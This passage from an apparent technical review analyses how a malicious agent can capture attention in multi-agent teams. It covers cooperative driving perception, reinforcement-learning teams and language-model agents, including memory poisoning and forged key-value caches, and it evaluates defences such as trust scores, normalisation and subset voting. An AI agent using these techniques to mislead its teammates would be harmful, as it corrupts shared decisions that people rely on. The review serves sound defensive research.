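| Graph network with averages, attacked | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| Graph network with medians, attacked | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 |

Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attacker having less weight in the average when there are more cars. In a plain average, that weight drops from one half with two cars to one sixth with six.

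Their tests with several attackers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In the graph network, one attacker among two cars reduced precision to 7.6, two coordinated attackers among four cars reduced it to 28.3, and three among six reduced it to 35.1. Half the cars were malicious each time, so the attackers' combined share of an average didn't fall, but precision still rose as the groups grew. The extra honest cars presumably helped by seeing the scene from more angles.

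Whether attention would still dilute the attacker's influence depends on the attacker's key. If the attacker changes only its value and its key scores about as well as the others, its weight will be close to $1/N$ and will fall as the team grows. If it can choose its key, the score it needs for 90% of the attention rises only from 2.2 with two agents to 3.8 with six. SOMBRA's results fit both predictions. Among 50 cars, the attacker's weight was near $1/N$ without the attention goal and above 90% with it.

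### Attention and averaging on the same data

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tests one kind of attack on three ways of merging car data, using the same simulated dataset. The attacker makes another vehicle appear slightly out of place. This is harder than inventing a vehicle, because honest cars report the true position and their reports outweigh a false one of ordinary strength.

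The attacker computes what its sensors would have recorded if the vehicle were in the false position, then multiplies the resulting features by a factor $\beta$. A small trained network makes further corrections. With AttFusion, the detection stayed near the true position at $\beta = 1$ and moved to the false one at $\beta = 1.5$. Above about 2.5, the detection matched the false position less closely, probably because the features no longer resembled the training data.

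The attack counted as successful if the detected outline overlapped the false one by more than half.

| System | How it combines messages | Chosen $\beta$ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | Attention between cars | 2.0 | about 75% |
| CoBEVT | A transformer, which also uses attention | 2.0 | 93.3% |
| V2VNet | Graph network without attention between cars | 3.0 | 94.0% |

CoBEVT did almost as badly as V2VNet, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention doesn't inherently resist manipulation. This is more cautious than a first reading of the results, in which attention looks harmless or even slightly protective.

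Even the 19-point gap between AttFusion and V2VNet is weak evidence. The researchers picked the $\beta$ that worked best for each system, so the attacker sent stronger features to V2VNet. The systems also differ in much more than their message weights. In Tu and colleagues' tests with four cars, a plain average and a graph network built on averages differed by 39 points under attack, though neither used attention.

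The attack also wasn't designed to capture attention, although multiplying features by $\beta$ may have raised the attacker's scores as a side effect in systems where features also act as keys. At most, the comparison suggests that attention doesn't necessarily increase the harm from an attacker who doesn't try to exploit it.

### Lowering the weight of a car that stands out

Wang and colleagues also designed a defence, LUCIA, which dampens the attention given to a suspicious sender. It compresses every car's feature map and adds up how far each map is from all the others. It then turns these distances into trust scores:

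$$T_i = 1 - \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{d_l}}$$

Here $d_i$ is car $i$'s total distance from the rest. The receiver multiplies each car's attention scores and weights by that car's trust score, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the tests against SOMBRA, LUCIA gave the attacker a trust score of 0 and the honest cars scores of 1, so the attacker received no attention. With AttFusion, the receiver still detected the targeted vehicle in 94% of frames when the vehicle was within range of the receiver's own sensors, and in 53% when it wasn't.

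Later studies found much weaker protection against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues' attack changes less than 0.3% of the locations in a feature map, which barely affects a distance computed over the whole map. Average trust in the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested LUCIA as a detector against several attacks on one to three objects. The chance that LUCIA rated an attacker as more suspicious than an honest car was between about 0.47 and 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5.

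The formula also lowers trust when every car is honest, because the amounts it subtracts always add up to 1. The car whose view differs most from the others then loses the most trust, even though it may be the only one that can see a hidden vehicle. LUCIA can dampen an attacker whose whole message looks unusual, but it has little effect on a small lie in an otherwise normal message.

### TarMAC and CommNet under attack

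In work from 2021 and 2022 on teams trained by reinforcement learning, Xue and colleagues attacked both TarMAC, which weights messages by attention, and a system that averages them. They picked one agent at random to be malicious and trained a network to alter that agent's messages so as to lower the team's reward.

| TarMAC in the traffic junction | Success without attack | Under attack | With message filter |
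|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, up to 5 cars | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.68% | 96.41 ± 1.38% |
| Hard, up to 20 cars | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.75 ± 7.29% | 93.23 ± 8.11% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five training runs. In the hard task, the interval under attack reaches 96%, above the normal success rate, so the drop there could be due to chance. The smaller drop with more cars is consistent with dilution, but the figures are too uncertain to confirm it.

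The filter uses one network to estimate which messages are malicious and another to rebuild those messages before the receivers combine them. The filter helped, but its protection was fragile. When Xue and colleagues kept a CommNet team's filter fixed and retrained the attacker against it, the team's return (its total reward) fell by about 30% in one version of the task and 20% in the other.

The CommNet test used a different game, in which three predators must cooperate to catch six prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The attack cut the team's return by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did.

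It is tempting to conclude that TarMAC is sturdier than CommNet, but there are several reasons not to:

- The tasks and measures differ. A 40% loss of return in a hunting game has no equivalent in percentage points of successful traffic.
- In a team of three, CommNet's original formula gives each loyal agent the average of two messages, so the attacker supplies half of it. A uniform weight in the traffic tasks would be as low as 5%.
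- Xue and colleagues stopped training CommNet's attacker once the return had fallen to a level they had set in advance. More training might have done more damage.

The results for TarMAC include success rates but not attention weights, so they don't show whether the attacker's message received a high weight from teammates or carried a damaging value at an ordinary weight.

The attack's penalty on the squared distance from the original message also discouraged the attacker from capturing attention. With a query of length 4, raising the score from zero to the 5.14 needed for 90% of the attention in a team of 20 requires moving the key by at least 5.14, a squared distance of about 26. An attacker penalized for distance may do better by making small changes to the value. TarMAC's modest losses are therefore poor evidence that it would withstand an insider free to send any key.

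### The same limit can favour one system

Standen and colleagues found a very large difference between two ways of communicating, neither of which uses attention. In one, agents share their full observations. In the other, called RIAL, each agent learns to send one of four symbols.

In the large traffic junction, with up to 20 cars, an outside attacker altered one victim's incoming messages in about half the time steps. The reward of the team that shared observations fell from −28.2 to −218.4, and its collisions rose from 0.14 to 18 per episode. The RIAL team's reward barely changed, from −25.8 to −24.9.

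RIAL's strength may come partly from the limit on the attacker, which could move any message by a distance of at most 1. RIAL's symbols are pairs of numbers such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at least 2 apart, so the attacker could move a message at most halfway to another symbol. Shared observations have no such gaps between them. The same limit therefore restricted the attacker more in RIAL than in the system that shares observations, a problem that a comparison of attention and averaging has to avoid.

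The RIAL cars may also have relied very little on the messages they received. The attack changed the victim's action in almost none of the steps where it intervened, compared with 99% when the cars shared observations. The control without messages would help show whether a team is robust or ignores its messages.

However, an attack can change a victim's actions without doing much harm. Another attack on the cars that shared observations changed the victim's action every time it intervened, but the reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.4. The interventions presumably came at moments when it made little difference whether the car braked.

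Some attacks even helped the team. In a simple navigation game, attacks in about a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04 with shared observations, and from 0.68 to as much as 1.38 with RIAL. Standen and colleagues think these teams had settled into mediocre habits and the false messages disrupted those habits. An experiment on badly trained teams could therefore make a high attention weight for the attacker look harmless or beneficial.

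### Attention between language-model agents

Language-model agents usually exchange text, and researchers have also measured how much attention a malicious teammate gets in this setting. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied teams of three agents, one of which was malicious and argued for a wrong answer. The teams answered exam questions in two rounds. In the second round, each agent read the other two agents' answers before giving its final one.

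Ahn and Chang measured attention in an honest agent, run by the model Gemma4-31B, just before it gave its final answer to one medical question. The agent gave the malicious agent's answer 0.35 times as much attention per token as the other honest agent's answer. When the team's shared memory contained an earlier record with the same false claim, this ratio rose to 0.76. The false passage in the memory got 2.60 times as much attention per token as the rest of the retrieved memory.

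If the two answers had been single messages competing for one receiver's attention, a ratio of 0.35 would give the malicious one 26% of their combined weight, and a ratio of 0.76 would give it 43%. Uniform weighting would give each message 50%, so the amplification factors would be about 0.52 and 0.86. The honest agent dampened the malicious answer in both cases, but less when the memory seemed to support it.

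The agents' answers changed much more than these two ratios. Across 255 questions, honest agents gave the false answer an average probability of 0.03 when they read the malicious agent's claim but had no false record in memory. With both the claim and the record, the average was 0.86. With the record alone it was 0.59, so the record accounted for most of the increase.

These ratios come from a single question, and they measure something quite different from a TarMAC weight:

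- A language model spreads its attention over all the tokens it has read, including the question and its own earlier text. A per-token ratio ignores the length of a message. At 0.35 per token, an answer three times as long as the honest one would still get slightly more attention in total.
- The model computes attention many times over. Ahn and Chang averaged all the heads in three of its layers, and by those layers the model may already have copied information from one token to another.
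- The sender writes words, not keys. The receiver's own network computes the keys, and in later layers they depend on everything that came before the words. A malicious agent can choose its wording but can't set a key directly.

Because of the last difference, a language model can detect that a claim is doubtful while it is forming the keys, which TarMAC cannot do. The keys of a false message may therefore differ from those of a true one. But in the example from Llama 3.1 8B that He and colleagues show, the untrustworthy messages got more attention than the benign one. With one example pointing each way, there is too little evidence to assume that language models generally dampen a liar's messages.

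### When agents share key-value caches

That protection disappears when agents exchange key-value caches instead of text, as in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, because the sender then supplies the keys. A compromised sender could alter the keys without changing any text it sends.

Suppose that an attacker supplies $m$ of the $n$ tokens a receiver attends to, and that each of its keys scores $s$ while all the others score zero. In a single attention head, its total share is

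$$a = \frac{m\,e^{s}}{m\,e^{s} + n - m}$$

If five agents each supply 1,000 tokens, the attacker needs a score of 3.58 to get 90% of the attention, the same as in a TarMAC team of five. If it sends 3,000 tokens while the others send 1,000 each, it needs only 2.48. If it sends 1,000 tokens but alters only one key and leaves the rest at zero, that key needs a score of 10.7. Sending a longer cache makes capture easier, so limiting one sender's influence requires considering how many tokens the receiver accepts as well as their keys.

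A real model repeats this calculation in many heads and layers, and a full cache contains separate keys for each. The attacker could target a few influential heads, but it would have to know which ones they are and estimate the receiver's queries there. The receiver could protect itself by asking for the original text and recomputing the keys, but it would lose the time that sharing the cache was meant to save.

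## What bounding the keys prevents, and what it costs

A receiver that accepts keys from its teammates can still limit how much any one key counts. A score depends on the lengths of the key and the query and the angle between them. The weights below again come from the formulas, not from a trained team. All other messages score zero unless the text gives other scores.

### A limit on key length

Suppose the receiver shortens every key longer than $B$ to length $B$ without changing its direction. The attacker's score then can't exceed

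$$s_{\max} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\, B}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

TarMAC's keys have 16 numbers, so with $B = 1$ and a query of length 4, the highest possible score is 1. In a team of 20, that gives the attacker 12.5% of the weight. But if the query has length 20.6, the same key scores 5.14 and gets 90% of the weight.

TarMAC's queries can grow that long. The receiver computes its query from a hidden state of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, which can be up to 11.3 long. A trained matrix that doubles this length produces a query of length 22.6. Longer queries also help a team that trains with short keys. Dividing every key by 4 and multiplying every query by 4 leaves all the scores the same, so the team can recover the sharp attention it would have had without the limit. If designers add the limit after training, the queries can't grow to compensate, but the limit may also shorten honest keys.

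Limiting key length stops an attacker from making up for a badly aimed key by lengthening it. The receiver has to enforce the limit, because a compromised sender can skip any step in its own network.

### Cosine attention and its temperature

A stricter method fixes both lengths. The receiver divides the query and each key by their own lengths, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and then divides by a temperature $\tau$:

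$$s = \frac{\cos\theta}{\tau}$$

A perfectly aligned key now scores $1/\tau$, and no key can score higher.

| Temperature | Weight of an aligned key, team of 5 | Team of 20 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 28.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 88.7% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

At a fixed temperature, adding honest teammates dilutes the attacker again. Two scores can differ by at most $2/\tau$, so the amplification factor can't exceed $e^{2/\tau}$, however large the team is. At a temperature of 1, that limit is 7.4.

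However, designers have a reason to lower the temperature as the team grows. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), which introduced this method for language models, notes that cosines lie too close together for the softmax to separate them well, so it multiplies them by a learned number whose starting value depends on the length of the training texts. A similar rule for agents would sharpen attention in larger teams, removing some of the protection that dilution provides.

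Even at a temperature of 0.1, the attacker has to aim more accurately than it would with a key of unlimited length. To get 90% of the weight in a team of 20, its key must be within 59 degrees of the query. A random direction in 16 dimensions is that close only about 2% of the time. One key can get 90% of the weight from two receivers only if their queries are no more than 118 degrees apart, whereas a key of unlimited length can do it at any angle below 180 degrees.

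The all-zero key may pass through normalisation unchanged. It has no direction to normalise, but many implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the key at zero. It can still capture attention when every honest key points away from the query. A receiver could prevent this by rejecting keys close to zero.

### How current language models use it

Normalising queries and keys, or QK-norm, is now common in language models. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 as examples. Developers use QK-norm to keep training stable, because queries and keys that grow without limit can produce scores so large that learning breaks down. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports, quotes the Qwen3 developers as adding it "to ensure stable training".

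These models usually multiply the normalised queries and keys by learned numbers called gains, often one for each dimension, instead of using a fixed temperature. How sharp the attention can become therefore depends on training. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score levelled off during training, but that the gains could still raise it slowly.

The limit that remains can be far too loose to prevent capture. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained small language models to look up values in artificial documents. For one position out of 224 to get 90% of the attention, its score must be 7.6 above the others. Across 50 training runs, the final gains allowed maximum scores between 33 and 52. Those figures assume that the query and key both concentrate on the dimension with the largest gains. But even if every gain equalled 1.47, the lowest average in those runs, a perfectly aligned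 key would score about 17.

No one appears to have tested QK-norm against keys that an adversary has designed. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked ordinary dot-product attention and left other kinds for future work, expecting them to be less vulnerable.

The closest evidence comes from *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), which normalises the keys but not the queries. This is meant to stop long keys from drawing attention away from everything else, while still letting the length of each query control how sharply attention is focused. In an agent team, a receiver that needed nothing could then form a short query and weight its teammates almost equally. A receiver that needed one particular report would form a long query, which a malicious teammate could exploit with a well-aimed false key.

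On a small image classifier, QUEST raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points without an attack and by 0.7 to 3.5 points under four attacks. On a larger model, accuracy under a single-step attack was 62.9% with QUEST and 59.0% with a version of QK-norm. Under a stronger attack with several steps, accuracy was 53.5% and 51.8%, respectively. These attacks made small changes across the whole image to cause a wrong classification, and none was designed to raise the score of a particular key. The results suggest that normalising keys doesn't weaken a model in general, but they provide little evidence about a teammate that writes its own key.

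### What honest senders lose

With normalised keys, a loyal agent can no longer mark a message as urgent by making its key longer. Language models do use key length this way. Tao and colleagues swapped the lengths of keys between texts in small trained models while keeping the keys' directions. This raised the prediction loss by 0.188 with standard attention, but by only 0.00012 with QK-norm.

Losing this signal need not make a model worse overall, because training can encode the same information elsewhere. In Tao and colleagues' largest models, with 7 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without it. QK-norm can do much more harm when length is the main clue. Govindarajan and colleagues built a toy task in which a model had to find the one item drawn from an unusual distribution and report its label. Training runs with QK-norm almost never succeeded, while 58%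 of those with QUEST did. The team attributes the failures to QK-norm discarding the lengths that would have given the model a first clue. For long texts, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that QK-norm can limit performance.

Starting with blunt attention may also make targeting harder to learn. In one of the two settings where *Shortcut Before Circuit* halved the initial gains, the models failed to learn the lookup within 16,000 training steps, while models with the usual gains had learned it by step 5,000. The limit on the scores did not cause the failure, since by the end of training the gains had raised it to 23 in one failed run and 37 in the other.

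### An impostor can claim whatever an honest agent can earn

Targeted communication is useful because one honest agent can get most of the weight. If agent 2 has found the blue shape that agent 4 needs, agent 4 should listen mainly to agent 2. At a temperature of 0.2 in a team of 20, a perfectly matched key gives agent 2 a weight of 88.7%. A compromised agent that copies this key gets the same weight when agent 2 isn't sending it. If both send it, each gets 47%, and agent 4 receives a blend of the true and false coordinates.

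Changing the temperature cannot separate the two cases, because the limit applies equally to both senders. The receiver needs evidence from outside the key, as in Mitchell and colleagues' filter, Xue and colleagues' filter or ADMAC.

Raising the temperature to 1 protects the team by moving attention back towards averaging. The impostor then gets at most 12.5% of the attention, but agent 2 is limited to the same share. Averaging may be good enough for some tasks, such as Das and colleagues' coloured shapes, where it did nearly as well as attention.

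A message with a low weight can still have a large effect on behaviour. If agents with nothing to report send values close to zero, agent 4's later layers can recover agent 2's coordinates by multiplying the average by 8, and training would reward this. The same layers would also multiply an impostor's coordinates by 8. A high temperature helps most when several honest messages bear on the same decision, because the average then still contains true content to counter the false content.

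### The receiver's own message

When a TarMAC receiver's own last message or a teammate's message scores highly, the attacker needs a higher score. If key length is unlimited, the attacker can still reach that score with a longer key.

Self-attention protects the receiver more reliably when scores are bounded. At a temperature of 0.2, if the receiver's own key matches its query perfectly, an attacker whose key also matches perfectly gets only 47% of the attention weight. But the receiver's own key will match this well mainly when the receiver doesn't need its teammates, for example after it has reached its target. While it is still searching, it needs to listen to others, and its own message offers little protection.

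A designer could instead reserve a fixed share of the average for the receiver's own message. No key could reduce that share, though the receiver would have to keep it even when a teammate had much better information.

### Several attention heads

If a receiver joins the outputs of several attention heads, an attacker that captures two of four heads leaves the other two carrying mostly content from honest teammates. This helps only if the later layers don't depend on the captured heads for the decision.

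If the attacker writes a separate key for each head, it can try to capture every head, although it has more queries to estimate. It has less freedom if the receiver computes every key and value from one broadcast embedding. Four heads with 16-number keys and values need 128 numbers, so an embedding of 64 numbers can't set them all independently. The attacker may have to accept a less damaging value to get a well-matched key. It doesn't need exact keys or values, though, so a shared embedding makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

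Attacks on image models show that having several attention heads does not by itself protect a model. Lovisotto and colleagues expected that fooling one head might not be enough, so they attacked all heads and layers at once, with an objective that favoured fooling a few heads thoroughly over shifting every head slightly. Their attacks caused large losses of accuracy in models with multiple heads.

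How much normalisation limits an attacker also depends on whether it applies to each head separately. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes headwise QK-norm, which fixes the key's length in each head, from layerwise QK-norm, which fixes only the total length across all heads. OLMo 2 and 3 use the layerwise version, according to *Cracks in the Foundation*. If an agent team did the same, an attacker could put the whole length into one head. With 32 heads, that head's key would be 5.7 times longer than if the length were split evenly. A score of 1 would become 5.7, raising the attacker's weight in that head from 12.5% to 94% in a team of 20.

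A designer could also give the heads different temperatures. Sharp heads would allow targeting, while a blunt head would stay close to the team average, in which one attacker could receive little weight. The later layers would still have to learn when to rely on each head, and they could learn this only from situations where an attacker caused the heads to disagree.

### Outvoting a captured calculation

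AME, the defence by Sun and colleagues that Yu and colleagues compared with ADMAC, instead makes sure that most calculations don't include a malicious message. Such a message may still completely control any calculation that does include it.

During training, each agent acts on its own history and $k$ randomly chosen messages. At run time, it applies the same trained policy to every subset of $k$ messages and combines the resulting actions. If the actions are discrete, such as gas or brake, it takes the most common one. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component. The policy could use attention within each subset, because a message that captures attention there affects only that subset's action.

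An agent in a team of 20 receives 19 messages. If one is malicious, it appears in $k/19$ of the subsets of size $k$, so most subsets are clean as long as $k$ is at most 9. The clean share is 52.6% at $k = 9$ and 89.5% at $k = 2$. With two malicious senders, most subsets are clean only if $k$ is at most 5.

For continuous actions, a clean majority guarantees that each number in the final action lies within the range that clean subsets produced. But if some clean subsets steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the median may go straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the range can be unsafe in extreme cases.

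When actions are discrete, the winning action must get more votes than there are contaminated subsets, which ensures that at least one clean subset chose it. A majority of clean subsets isn't enough, because they can split their votes. At $k = 9$, if 30% of all subsets vote for left and 22.6% for right, all of them clean, the attacker's 47.4% can make a third action win. At $k = 2$, the condition is much easier to meet, because the winner needs only more than 10.5% of the votes. The agent can check the condition at every step by counting the votes.

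The guarantee also depends on the receiver's own history, which all the subsets use. If earlier false messages have altered the receiver's memory, even a clean subset starts from a corrupted state. In TarMAC, the hidden state takes in an averaged message at every step, so leaving the attacker out of the current subset doesn't undo its past influence. When there are several rounds of communication, loyal agents can also pass on false content, and then more than one message is contaminated.

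Small subsets work badly when only one teammate holds a vital fact. If only one honest agent has seen a hidden car, its message appears in 47.4% of the subsets at $k = 9$, the same share as a lone attacker's. If all the other subsets vote for gas, they outvote its warning. At $k = 2$, only 10.5% of the subsets include the warning. Sun and colleagues designed AME for teams whose honest messages overlap.

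Considering every subset can also take a lot of computation. There are 171 pairs of 19 messages, but 92,378 subsets of nine. The agent can use a random sample instead, but then the guarantee holds only with some probability. At $k = 9$, clean subsets outnumber the rest so narrowly that even 1,001 random subsets have a clean majority only about 95% of the time. At $k = 2$, any 37 different pairs always have a clean majority, because only 18 pairs contain the attacker.

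### What Sun and colleagues' experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested AME with pairs of messages on three tasks. In the first, nine agents searched for food of their own colour and told each other what they had seen. In the second, ten distributors shared the demand they had observed so that each could stock the right products. In the third, nine agents classified handwritten digits from small patches of the image. The attackers learned which messages would most harm one chosen victim.

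In the first two tasks, undefended agents' reward fell sharply, sometimes below that of agents that didn't communicate. Adversarial training was no better. With AME, the reward under one or two attackers was close to the reward without an attack. Under three attackers, which is more than the guarantee covers, it was still well above the other teams' reward.

The digit task is the most relevant to attention because the undefended agents averaged their messages. Sun and colleagues limited every number in a false message to between −3 and 3, but the learned attacks still reduced accuracy significantly. Bounding the values and weighting messages equally therefore doesn't make a small team safe. AME stayed robust. The attacker supplies half the average in any pair that contains it, instead of an eighth, but only a quarter of the pairs contain it, so the other pairs can outvote those.

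Voting may account for only part of AME's benefit. In the food task with two attackers, agents that acted on a single random pair of messages at each step, without voting, still did much better than undefended agents, even though such a pair includes an attacker's message 46% of the time. These agents had trained on two messages at a time, which may have taught them to rely less on any one message.

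Sun and colleagues also used the policy to look for attackers, by comparing the action that each message alone would lead to with the median action. In a test with two compromised agents and six honest ones, the compromised agents' messages led to actions further from the median. Removing suspects first would allow larger subsets, giving the agent more information to use. In a team of 30 with three attackers, removing one of them raises the largest safe $k$ from 5 to 8. But, as with LUCIA, this method could also penalise an honest agent that is the only one to see a hidden car.
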